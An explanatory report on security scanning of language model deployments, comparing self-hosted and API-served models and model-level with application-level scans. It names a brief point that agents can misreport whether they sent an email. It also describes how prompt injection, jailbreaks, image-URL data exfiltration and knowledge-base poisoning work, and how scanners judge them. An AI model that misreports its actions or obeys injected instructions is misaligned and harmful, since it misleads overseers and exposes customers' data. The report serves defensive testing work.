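# Security scanning of self-hosted and API-served language models: which vulnerabilities differ

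## The parts of a deployment and who controls them

A large language model is a program that generates text one fragment at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. To use the model, someone has to load the weights onto suitable hardware and keep the model running. An organisation can self-host the model on machines and software that it controls, or it can pay a provider to run the model and send requests over the network through an application programming interface (API). In the second case, the model is API-served.

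Security scanning is the search for weaknesses in such a deployment that an attacker could use. The term covers very different activities. One scanner checks a downloaded file for malicious code, while another sends a chatbot hundreds of hostile prompts and counts the failures. The scans an organisation can run depend on which parts of the deployment it controls. A self-hoster has to scan its own model files because nobody else will, while an API customer cannot open the provider's files.

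### One request, layer by layer

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of language models offered as a service and divided the service into five layers: model supply, serving engine (which they call the inference runtime), interface, context assembly, and output with its downstream use. The layers are ordered from the provider's assets outward to the user, but a request takes a different route. Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant whether she can return opened headphones.

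The model supply layer is in place before a user types anything. It includes the training data, the base model, the later training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that fit a model to a particular task. Much of this comes from outside parties. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets, carries more than three million models according to IT之家's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026), and its users added about two million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of 2026.

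Her question goes first to the shop's own application, which assembles the context, meaning everything the model will read before it answers, into one prompt. The context includes the shop's standing instructions, her question, the earlier turns of the conversation, a passage from the returns policy and perhaps the result of an order lookup. If the assistant is an agent, meaning its outputs can trigger further tool calls, the results of those calls go back into the context and the cycle repeats.

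The prompt then reaches the interface, a gateway that authenticates the caller, enforces rate limits and content policies, and counts tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) for billing. The interface also determines how much an outsider can observe. Some interfaces return only text, while others also return log-probabilities, the model's numerical scores for candidate tokens, which give an attacker more information. An API customer can see what the provider ran and what it charged for only through this gateway.

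The serving engine sits behind it and is the software that loads the weights and computes the answer. It processes requests from several customers together and caches intermediate results so it doesn't have to recompute a prompt opening it has already handled. The recipe page *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* for vLLM, one such engine, gives a single command that loads an open-weight model of 119 billion parameters and sets options such as the maximum context length and the parser that turns the model's text into tool calls. A hosted provider makes these choices out of the customer's sight, while a self-hoster makes them directly or accepts the defaults without noticing there was a choice.

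The last part is the output. If the assistant only shows text, a failure produces at worst a bad answer on a screen, but the same failure costs money if the assistant can issue refunds.

### Where trust runs out

Zhou and colleagues draw five trust boundaries between parties that have no particular reason to trust each other. One separates the client from the interface, because anyone who can send prompts can send hostile ones. Another separates tenants, the customers who share a serving engine, because response times can reveal to one tenant what another put in its prompts. A third separates the customer from the provider, who receives the customer's data and returns little more than a claim about which model ran and how many tokens it consumed. A fourth, the supply-chain boundary, separates the provider from the upstream sources of its data, model files and software libraries.

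The remaining boundary lies inside the context. The shop's instructions deserve more trust than the customer's message, which deserves more trust than a web page the application fetched. Current models process all three as tokens in one sequence, and nothing in the models enforces that ranking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar ranking for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools: the host application has the most trust, a tool server has conditional trust, and the outside services behind that server have none. A malicious tool server can still plant instructions in the content it returns.

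In a self-hosted deployment, the deployer takes on the provider's role, so the boundary between customer and provider disappears for the model itself. The deployer also becomes responsible for guarding the supply-chain boundary, which a hosted provider would otherwise have guarded. The tenants are now departments or users on the same server. The boundary inside the context does not change, because it results from how models process text, regardless of who owns the hardware.

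Zhou and colleagues construct an example in which an application that retrieves web pages calls a commercial model through a reseller. Instructions on an attacker's page enter the context, and the agent then sends that context to an address the attacker controls. Another tenant recovers the application's system prompt from cache timing, and the reseller secretly substitutes a cheaper model and overcounts tokens. Moving the application to the deployer's own servers removes the reseller, but the attack through the web page still works. The move also removes the risk from other tenants, unless users who distrust each other share the new server.

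Running a model locally does not by itself make the data safe. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of consumer software for running models locally, treats loading the model file safely, limiting how long prompts stay in memory and keeping clients separate as independent problems. A model can load safely while old prompts remain in memory, and a wrapper program can write those prompts to disk even if the operator clears the memory.

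### Open or closed, self-hosted or rented

A model is open-weight if its developer lets others download the weights, and closed if the developer keeps them private. People often confuse this distinction with whether a model is self-hosted or API-served, which depends on who runs it.

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon as available only through an API. Among open-weight models, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026 and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. The developer's name doesn't reliably show whether a model is open-weight or closed, since Alibaba has published weights for Qwen 3 but offers Qwen4-Max only through an API.

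Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source AI. A self-hoster can therefore inspect a model's weights but cannot trace them back to the data that produced them.

A developer can offer a model both through an API and as downloadable weights, but the two versions can differ. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the French company Mistral offered Mistral Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. Mistral gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the two releases, so a scan of the API preview would have tested a different model from the one released for download under the same name.

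Most of the confusion arises when customers rent an open-weight model from a third party, which is common. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, showing that 60% of the token requests it received from the United States in August 2026 went to open-weight models. Those customers could in principle download the weights and examine them, but they cannot examine the copy that the host loaded, which may run at lower numerical precision or behind filters the host chose. Zhou and colleagues point out that a customer who buys through an intermediary needs some additional mechanism to verify which model is answering.

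A closed model can also run in a dedicated or private deployment, where the customer controls or audits the environment that holds the weights. Banks, hospitals and governments often buy models this way. The customer may control the network and the machines but still be unable to read the weights, because hardware isolation can protect them even on the customer's own equipment. Whether this counts as self-hosting depends on who administers the serving software, which is best checked in the contract. Buying a closed model through a cloud marketplace is different, because the customer is still renting access to it. Fable 5.2, for example, is sold this way through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

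A closed model can be built on an open one. Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its proprietary coding model on the open weights of Kimi K2.5. Anysphere could inspect and alter the base model, but the model its customers get is closed.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a decentralised form, in which different parties run different layers or pieces of one model. Most organisations choose one of three simpler arrangements, and the table shows the five layers for each. "Deployer" means the organisation that builds the application, such as the shop.

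| Layer | Closed model, developer's API | Open weights, third party's API | Open weights, self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supply | The developer trains the model and holds the only files | The developer trains it; the host chooses which copy to load and at what precision | The developer trains it; the deployer chooses, stores, checks and may alter the copy |
| Serving engine | Provider | Host | Deployer |
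| Interface | Provider | Host, sometimes with a router in front | Deployer |
| Context assembly | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Output and downstream use | Deployer, after any filtering by the provider | Deployer, after any filtering by the host | Deployer |

The lower two rows cover the parts of the application that read untrusted text and act on the result, and they barely change from column to column. Even there, the application's owner may have less control than the table suggests. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a retail website that embeds another company's chatbot through an external script. If an attacker compromises that script, the retailer has a security problem in code it didn't write.

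### Attacks, safeguards and merely bad answers

The shop's assistant has a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that the shop places before the customer's input, such as to discuss only orders and never to approve a refund above a fixed sum. The assistant also uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application fetches the current returns policy from its document store, the knowledge base, and places the passage in the prompt so that the model can answer from it.

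A guardrail is a filter or classifier outside the model that checks what goes in or comes out, such as one that blocks any reply containing a card number. Since March 2026, Mistral's customers have been able to attach their own guardrails to an agent through the company's API. A developer can also train refusals into the weights, and these come with a downloaded model. Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests in the company's own tests. The Russian technology site iXBT relayed Mistral's warning that the download does not include the filters on Mistral's servers (*Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*, 2026). Anyone who runs the model locally has to supply replacements for those filters.

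Safeguards can also differ between two hosted products. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations, and TecAdmin says it has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. A test of one product would be weak evidence about the other in those two fields.

A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its training or instructions tell it to refuse. For example, a customer might get the assistant to write malware by presenting the request as fiction. In direct prompt injection, the user overrides the application's instructions. A customer might claim to be a supervisor and say that the refund limit no longer applies, and the assistant then pays a refund above the limit. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content the assistant will read, such as a product review. When an innocent customer asks for a summary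 of the reviews, the assistant follows the hidden instructions. The categories overlap, since a user can override a system prompt to get forbidden content, so it helps to ask who wrote the hostile text and whose rule it broke.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary can use to break a rule the system is supposed to keep. Wrong answers that involve no adversary fall outside this definition. Suppose a shop's assistant promises a 90-day return window when the policy allows 30. The shop has a quality problem if the assistant read an outdated document, but a vulnerability if an outsider planted the passage. Zhou and colleagues accordingly exclude adversary-free hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods unprompted, from their review except where it interacts with the service.

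*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as vulnerable if it meaningfully complies with the attacker's aim, even when it opens with a refusal. It classes complete silence as non-vulnerable but tracks it as a separate failure. Treating silence as non-vulnerable is reasonable for a security test, but a shop would not consider its assistant successful if it failed to answer ordinary customers.

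### Four kinds of scan

"Model scanning" can mean inspecting files or sending prompts to a model, and a buyer of security tools should find out which one a vendor means. Zhou and colleagues cite a file-inspection study that traced the flow of untrusted data through code on Hugging Face, without prompting any model. It found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset-loading scripts, all of which execute code when loaded. Jaiswal and colleagues used prompts to run 94 prompt-injection and 73 jailbreak scenarios against ten small open-weight models, a method that would not reveal malicious code in a file.

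A file scan checks model files for malicious code or tampering. An infrastructure scan checks the software around the model for known flaws, open ports and missing authentication, as a security team would check any other server. The other two kinds test behaviour. In a model-level scan, the tester sends prompts straight to the model's endpoint, the network address at which it accepts requests. In an application-level scan, the tester sends prompts through the finished application, including its system prompt, retrieval, tools and filters. Only the application-level scan could show that the shop's assistant will pay an excessive refund, because the bare model has no refund tool.

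Passing one kind of security scan does not mean a deployment would pass another. According to Uren, the American delivery company DoorDash, which uses Chinese open-weight models, told congressional investigators that it validates model files with cryptographic hashes and permits only secure file formats. A matching hash shows that a file is the one the developer released, but it is not evidence of how the model behaves. DoorDash also treats the model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on overlapping guardrails.

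A self-hoster of open weights can run all four scans. A customer of a closed API can run both behavioural scans, within the provider's terms, and an infrastructure scan of its own application, but has no model files to inspect. A customer renting hosted open weights can scan a downloaded copy of the files but must trust that the host loaded the same ones. Some boundaries have no standard test in any arrangement. Zhou and colleagues found that existing benchmarks test almost exclusively the model's behaviour, and that no public benchmark covers timing leaks between tenants, substitution of one model for another, or attacks that run up the bill.

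## Why scanning the model and scanning the application give different results

Model-level and application-level scans can often use the same program and hostile prompts, yet their scores usually differ. Part of the gap comes from the instructions, documents, tools and filters that the application adds around the model. Scoring can also contribute, because the tester has to decide what counts as one attempt and what counts as a failure, and the judge makes mistakes in applying those definitions. A security team has to rule out scoring as the cause of a lower score before attributing it to guardrails.

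### How a behavioural scan works

garak is an open-source scanner that the chip maker NVIDIA maintains. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to Nmap, a program that discovers the machines on a network by sending packets and analysing the replies. garak sends prompts instead and analyses the text that comes back.

A garak run needs a generator, which is anything that returns text when it receives text. It can be a model file on the tester's own disk, a commercial API or a web service that garak reaches through a configurable connector. The choice of generator determines the kind of scan. The scan is model-level if the tester points garak at the endpoint of the online shop's model, and application-level if she points it at the shop's chat service.

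The prompts come from probes, each of which tries to provoke one kind of failure and may send thousands of prompts. Some probes ask for malware. Others put a forbidden request inside a role-play or hide an instruction in encoded text. One asks for programming help and checks whether the model recommends software packages that don't exist, since an attacker could register an invented name and publish malicious code under it. Optional components called buffs paraphrase, translate or re-encode the prompts before they are sent, which shows whether a refusal depends on the exact wording.

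Garak's detectors then examine the responses. Many look for fixed strings, such as a phrase that a jailbroken model typically prints. The package detector looks up each recommended package name in the public repository. Other detectors are small machine-learning classifiers trained to recognise toxic text or false claims. A harness chooses the probes and passes each response to the right detectors. The tester gets a log of every prompt and response, a shorter log of the attacks that appear to have succeeded, and a summary page.

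Fixed prompts become less useful as developers train models to refuse them, so garak also includes an adaptive probe. Derczynski and colleagues trained a small language model on conversations in which people had provoked toxic replies, then used it to converse with seven target models. It drew toxic replies from all seven, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. Those targets are long out of date, but newer scanners use the same method with stronger attack models.

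Derczynski and colleagues argue against treating garak's results as a benchmark. They consider a response a failure only if it breaks a policy set for the system, and a bare model may have no such policy. For example, a model that writes violent scenes on request may be suitable for a novelist's writing tool but embarrass a shop that deploys it. They also exclude code execution and missing access controls from garak's scope because those problems arise in the wider system.

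The project has since moved towards testing whole systems. According to garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, whether a model's behaviour is acceptable depends on the context in which the model runs. The newer context-aware mode first asks for each behaviour without an attack, because a jailbreak achieves nothing if the model would have given the same output anyway. As of July 2026, the developers still called the mode experimental and incomplete. Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar* lists version 0.17.0 as the September 2026 release.

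Another recent probe targets agents. It uses a second model to study each of the agent's tools, write attacks for that tool and improve them after each failure, with five attempts per tool by default. According to the garak documentation, the probe is off by default and checks for success by talking to the agent. This check can be wrong because an agent can report sending an email it never sent, or send one without mentioning it. A tester who owns the application can read the tool's log to confirm whether the email was sent.

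Red Hat, which sells software for running models on a company's own servers, uses garak in an automated assessment. The target can be a bare model endpoint or a model with guardrails in front, according to Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment*. The assessment first sends each harmful request unmodified. It then retries the refused requests using hostile system prompts, altered versions of those prompts, translation into Chinese, and finally an attacker model that rewrites the request in response to each refusal. Red Hat offers the feature as a preview and doesn't recommend it for production use.

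Several of these attacks replace the system prompt. A customer of the shop cannot do that, because the shop's application writes the system prompt, so some failures that the assessment finds on a bare endpoint would not occur in the finished assistant. The assessment also does not plant documents or tamper with tool results, which is how an outsider would attack an application with retrieval.

### What four scanners made of the same models

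*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compares four free scanners on the same four models. Besides garak, it tests PyRIT, a Microsoft toolkit in which one language model writes the attacks and another judges them; Giskard, which tailors its tests to a description of the application; and CyberSecEval, a Meta suite that concentrates on insecure and malicious code. The table gives the share of jailbreak prompts that each scanner's own judge counted as successful.

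| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |

These tools and models date from 2024, so the individual numbers no longer matter to a buyer, but the differences between scanners still do. Command R looks fairly safe under PyRIT, at 8%, and highly vulnerable under garak, at 73%. The worst-performing model also depends on the scanner: it is Command R under garak and Mistral Small under PyRIT.

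Some of the spread comes from differences in prompts, and some from errors in judging the responses. Brokman and colleagues labelled more than a thousand responses by hand and compared their labels with the scanners' verdicts. In garak's worst case, the error rate in detecting successful attacks reached 37%. One fixed rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a response in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another rule missed a successful jailbreak because the model had left out a colon. Language-model judges made subtler mistakes. One scored a reply containing both a refusal and the forbidden advice as a refusal, even though the judge's explanation mentioned the advice.

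A newer study, *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of changing only the judge. It ran 25 of garak's attack categories against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, collected about 23,000 prompt-response pairs, and scored the same responses with both garak's default detectors and a language model, Grok-4.1. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In the category that tests whether a model accepts misleading claims, they disagreed on 97% of responses, so changing the judge would turn a terrible score into an excellent one, or the reverse, without any change in the model.

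To see which judge was more accurate, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, check the responses in the 22 unstable categories. Grok-4.1 matched GPT-5.2's verdicts 89% of the time. The default detectors matched them 72% of the time overall, but only 21% of the time on requests for malware. These accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2 being right. The first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%, which is reassuring, but one person labelling 200 responses across 25 categories leaves much unverified in any single category.

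Replacing every default detector with the language model added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. Accuracy was highest with 17 detectors replaced and fell slightly after that, because fixed rules did better in four categories. One of these categories tests whether the model repeats a known test string, which a text search can detect without error. A scanner should therefore use a rule to check for an exact string and a language model when the result depends on meaning.

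Erez and colleagues tested version 0.13.2 of garak, whose developers now measure its detectors themselves against labelled examples. The tool's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes scores for precision (the share of flagged responses that are real failures) and recall (the share of real failures that the detector flags). Some detectors still have no scores, so it is worth checking whether a category's detector has them before relying on its results.

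### Counting attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 2% and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Testers can therefore report either 2% or 64% for the same system, depending on whether they give the success rate per attempt or the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

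Attempts are often not independent, so an attacker's chance of success can be higher or lower than independence would predict. Suppose the 2% is an average over fifty prompts, one of which always works while the other forty-nine never do. An attacker who picks one prompt at random and repeats it fifty times succeeds 2% of the time, while an attacker who tries each prompt once always succeeds. Repetition also achieves little when the operator has set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, because the model then gives nearly the same answer every time. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so later attempts are better than the first, but an operator who suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests may prevent those later attempts.

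garak now reports a figure for persistence beside the plain rate. garak's *Reporting* defines hit@k as the chance that at least one of *k* responses to a prompt is a failure, averaged over prompts. If a prompt received *n* responses and *c* of them were failures, the estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. With one failure in five responses, a random pair of responses includes the failure with probability 1 − 6/10, or 40%. The documentation gives an example with five prompts in which hit@1 is 20% and hit@5 is 100%. Independent attempts at 20% would have given about 67% on average over five tries. The observed 100% reflects how the failures happened to fall, one on each prompt.

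An application can score better than its underlying model without being any safer if it is tested with fewer attempts. Requests to a finished application are slower and may trigger real actions, so a tester is likely to send fewer of them. Suppose each attack attempt has a 2% chance of success against either the model or the application. With 50 independent attempts against the model and 5 against the application, the chance of at least one success is 64% for the model and 9.6% for the application, which makes the application appear more than six times safer.

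The success rate also depends on what is counted. Red Hat's assessment divides the number of prompts that succeeded under any strategy by the total number of prompts. If 5 of 100 harmful prompts succeed unmodified, 10 more after a hostile system prompt is added, 3 more after translation and 12 more after rewriting, Red Hat's method gives 30%. If the tester tried each strategy once on each remaining prompt, there were 362 attempts, and the success rate per attempt is 8.3%.

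Results also depend on how a scan counts failed requests. Red Hat's assessment marks a prompt as refused whenever the target returns an HTTP error, whereas garak's reports exclude responses that it could not score from the total. If 40 of 100 requests hit a rate limit and 12 of the other 60 succeed, the attack success rate is 12% under Red Hat's rule and 20% under garak's. Applications tend to have more parts that can reject a request or time out, so Red Hat's rule can make them look safer than they are. Derczynski and colleagues had a similar problem when the API of Cohere, a model provider, rejected so many of their toxic prompts that they couldn't complete the test.

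Success rates from different reports may not be comparable. *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* argues that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons of unlike quantities or on measurements with low validity. *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a blog post from the testing software vendor Promptfoo, puts the effect of the number of attempts, the definition of success and the choice of prompts at 50 percentage points or more. A comparison between a model and the application built on it needs the same prompts, number of attempts, error handling and judge.

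### How judge errors distort a rate

Suppose 5% of responses are real failures. The judge catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe responses. The scan then reports a failure rate of 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25%, nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the responses it flags are safe.

The judge's false alarms (4.75% of all responses) slightly outnumber the real failures it catches (4.5%), because its small error rate on safe responses applies to a much larger group. The false alarms also hide progress, since a system with no real failures would still score 5%. If the shop cuts its true failure rate from 5% to 1%, the measured rate falls from 9.25% to 5.85%, so a fivefold improvement looks like a reduction of just over a third.

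A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported rate and dividing the result by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. In this example, (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, which is the true rate. garak can include a detector's measured error rates when it computes a confidence interval, the range within which the true rate plausibly lies. If those rates haven't been measured, garak treats the detector as error-free, so the interval accounts only for random variation in the sample.

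The correction works only if the judge makes the same errors on both targets, which is doubtful here. A bare model tends to refuse in standard phrases that a detector can recognise. The shop's assistant may answer a hostile prompt with "I can only help with orders and returns", which a detector that looks for standard refusals could count as compliance. The application can then score worse than its model because of how it words its refusals. Testers can address this by labelling a sample of responses from each target by hand, perhaps a few hundred, and estimating the judge's errors separately for each.

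### Four combinations of pass and fail

Once the scoring is consistent, the two scans can agree or disagree in four ways.

| Model-level scan | Application-level scan | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The model resists the tested attacks and the application adds no new weakness, or the tests were too narrow |
| Fail | Pass | A guardrail or the system prompt stopped the attack, the application lacks something the attack needs, or the request never reached the model |
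| Pass | Fail | The attack arrived in a document or tool result, or the application gave the model a secret, a permission or an output channel |
| Fail | Fail | The model has the weakness and nothing in the application stops it |

An application can fail a security scan even when its model passes, because building the application can add weaknesses. A bare model has no refund tool to misuse and no system prompt to reveal. The system prompt can also make the model less careful, for instance with an instruction to do whatever it takes to satisfy the customer.

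When the model fails a scan that the application passes, the tester should find out what stopped the attack. A guardrail that recognises a whole class of requests provides real protection. A length limit that cut off a long prompt provides very little, since the attacker can shorten the prompt. If every request was rejected because the login had expired, the rejections provide no protection and the scan is void.

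Suppose the shop sends 1,000 hostile prompts straight to its model and 120 succeed, a rate of 12%. It then sends the same prompts through the assistant, where guardrails stop 108 of those 120, leaving 12 that succeed, a rate of 1.2%. In a separate test, the shop plants 40 documents containing hidden instructions in its knowledge base and asks ordinary customer questions that retrieve them. The assistant follows the hidden instructions in 10 cases, a rate of 25%.

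The direct scan could not have found those 10 failures however many prompts it sent, because the model's endpoint is not connected to the knowledge base. The guardrails missed them too, perhaps because they checked only what customers typed. Pooling the results into 22 failures in 1,040 tests, or 2.1%, would be a mistake because that figure mostly reflects the shop's choice to run 1,000 tests of one kind and 40 of the other.

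The small test is also less precise. The 95% confidence interval for 10 failures in 40 is about 14% to 40%, while for 12 in 1,000 it is about 0.7% to 2.1%. The first range is far above the second, so the shop has enough evidence to fix retrieval first. But a later drop from 10 failures to 7 wouldn't be enough to show an improvement.

The 108 failures stay blocked only while the guardrails detect the attacks. If attackers find phrasing that halves the guardrails' catch rate, 66 of the 120 failures get through instead of 12. The shop should also test the guardrails on harmless questions, since a filter that blocks everything would have scored perfectly on the hostile set. At 10,000 ordinary questions a day, a guardrail that wrongly blocks 1% of them turns away 100.

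### What a successful injection can do

A behavioural scan usually records whether the model followed a hostile instruction, but the damage depends on what the application lets the model do next. For example, a product review might contain hidden text that tells the assistant to send the customer's latest order, with her name and address, to an outside email address. Suppose the model tries to obey in 20 of 100 trials when customers ask for a summary of the reviews. The table shows four ways to build the assistant around the same model.

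| Design of the assistant | Orders that reach the attacker, per 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Reads orders and reviews, and replies only in plain text | 0 |
| Can also send email to any address | 20 |
| Can send email to any address after an employee approves, and employees catch nine in ten bad messages | 2 |
| Can send email only to the address in the customer's account | 0 |

A model-level scan would give the same score for every row. The hidden text can still make the read-only assistant produce a false summary or urge the customer to visit a fraudulent site. But no private data leaks, and the harm depends on whether she believes what she reads.

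The words "plain text" in the first row matter because many chat windows display images that the model's reply refers to by web address. If the injected text gets the model to write an image address that contains the order details and points to the attacker's server, the customer's browser sends the details there when it requests the image, without using an email tool. Output handling, meaning what the application does with the model's text, can therefore let a read-only assistant send data out. It can cause similar problems if the application runs the model's output as code or inserts it into a database query without checks.

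People often trust human approval too much. The hypothetical rate of nine in ten assumes that the employee sees the recipient and the full content and has time to read them. Someone who approves 300 routine messages a day will miss more. Approval works best for rare and costly actions, such as large refunds. A fixed limit in the tool is more dependable for common actions. The limit in the last row holds whatever the model writes, because program code enforces it.

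Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account of Microsoft's attacks on its own products. They advise testers to begin with what the system can do and where people will use it, because the same model carries different risks as a writing assistant and as a tool that summarises patient records. They also found that simple techniques often suffice, so a team that concentrates on mathematically optimised attacks against the model may miss an easier attack through the application.

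### Designs that keep untrusted text away from tools

Filters sometimes miss malicious text, so some applications are designed to limit what an injection can do when the model obeys it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The shop could follow this principle by giving the reviews to a separate model call that has no tools or access to orders and can return only a score from one to five. A malicious review could still falsify the score, but it couldn't make the model send anything.

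Such restrictions make the assistant less flexible, because it can no longer quote a useful review or act on what it reads there. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that keeps more of that flexibility. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that says which tools to call and in what order. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts values such as a date or an address. A conventional interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. In the email example, the interpreter would have a record that the recipient's address came from a product review, and a policy could forbid sending order data to that address.

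Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents that use tools. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an undefended agent completed 84%. A loss of seven percentage points is moderate for an assistant that handles private data, though developers also have to write the policies and keep them up to date. The guarantees cover the agent's actions and the flow of data, but they don't stop a malicious review from making a summary false.

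Following the same reasoning, DoorDash treats every action its models propose as untrusted. A scan of the model alone doesn't measure this protection, because it doesn't make the model itself any harder to fool. Only a test of the whole application can show whether the policy blocks a call that the model was tricked into proposing.

### Whether an application-level scan is enough

Running only the application-level scan would be simpler than running both, and it would be the better choice for a team with time for just one behavioural scan right before launch. Customers and outside attackers interact with the finished assistant, so its failures are the ones that cause harm. A model's failure to refuse a request may not matter if the application never passes that request on. Testing the assistant also covers retrieval and tools, which a direct scan of the model cannot reach.

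The case for scanning only the application weakens when the team has to act on the results. In the constructed example, an application-level scan alone would have reported 12 failures in 1,000, and the shop might have concluded that its model was fairly robust. The model actually fails ten times as often, and the guardrails account for the whole difference. The model's weakness matters when someone switches off a guardrail to reduce delays, connects the same model to an internal tool that has no guardrails, or learns to evade the filter.

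Direct scans also help locate the cause of a failure, which a single score for the whole assistant cannot do. If a hostile prompt succeeds against the assistant, the tester can send it to the bare model, then to the model with the system prompt, and then add the retrieved documents and the guardrails one at a time. If the bare model refuses but complies once the system prompt is added, the shop should rewrite the system prompt, and replacing the model would probably waste money. If the bare model complies, a different model or further training may be the more lasting fix.

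Scanning the model directly also has practical advantages. If a company builds ten assistants on one model, a direct scan tests their shared component once. The scan is easier to repeat with each new version of the weights, and it involves no live tools, so a successful attack cannot issue a real refund. These advantages are largest for a self-hoster, who can send prompts to the model without any filters. A customer of a closed API can bypass her own application, but the provider may still filter her prompts or the model's responses, in which case her scan measures the model and the filters together.

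A good model-level score is still no substitute for testing the application. A low direct rate shows that the model resists a particular set of prompts under a particular judge, not what the refund tool will accept. Neither behavioural scan covers ordinary software flaws. Microsoft's testers found one in a video-processing application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media library. A malicious video file could have given an attacker access to internal resources, regardless of which requests the model refused.

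## How knowledge bases change the findings

A knowledge base puts text in the prompt that neither the user nor the developer typed. Some of that text may come from an attacker, and some may be confidential. Even harmless documents can change how often a model refuses harmful requests, so a refusal rate measured on the model alone may not hold once the application adds retrieval.

### From document to prompt

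Suppose the shop's knowledge base holds its returns policy, product manuals, customer reviews and a file of supplier prices. Before any customer asks a question, an indexing program splits each document into short passages. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, split a copy of English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words.

Hostile text usually enters at this step, because the program indexes whatever its sources contain, including reviews and public web pages that outsiders can write or edit. Splitting can also remove a file's access restrictions from its text. If only purchasing staff may open the supplier file, but the program copies the text without the file's permissions, anyone who can search the knowledge base can see the supplier's prices.

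An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The program stores the vectors, usually with the text, in a vector database. Anyone who can connect to that database can read the passages without using the assistant, and anyone with write access can add new ones.

When a customer asks whether she can return opened headphones, the application converts her question into a vector, and the database returns the passages with the closest vectors, often five. Unless the developer adds further checks, the search ranks passages by similarity alone, without checking whether they are true or whether this customer is allowed to read them.

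Finally, the application inserts the retrieved passages into the prompt. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted content can persist across queries and sessions. A poisoned passage can affect every customer whose question retrieves it, whereas a jailbreak typed into a chat normally affects only that chat.

### Five passages among millions

In Zou and colleagues' attack, the attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then plants passages supporting that answer in the knowledge base. In their example, the passages make a system name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. The passages contain no instructions, so a filter that looks for hidden commands won't detect them. The attacker cannot read the knowledge base or query the model. In the harder version, the attacker also has no access to the embedding model.

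A planted passage works only if the search returns it for the chosen question and the model gives the false answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, one that matches the question and one that states the false answer as fact. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the search reliably returned passages containing only the first part, but the attack succeeded 3% of the time. Passages with only the second part succeeded 69% of the time, and passages with both succeeded 97% of the time.

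The main experiment used 100 questions from each of three datasets, with five planted passages per question and knowledge bases of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions.

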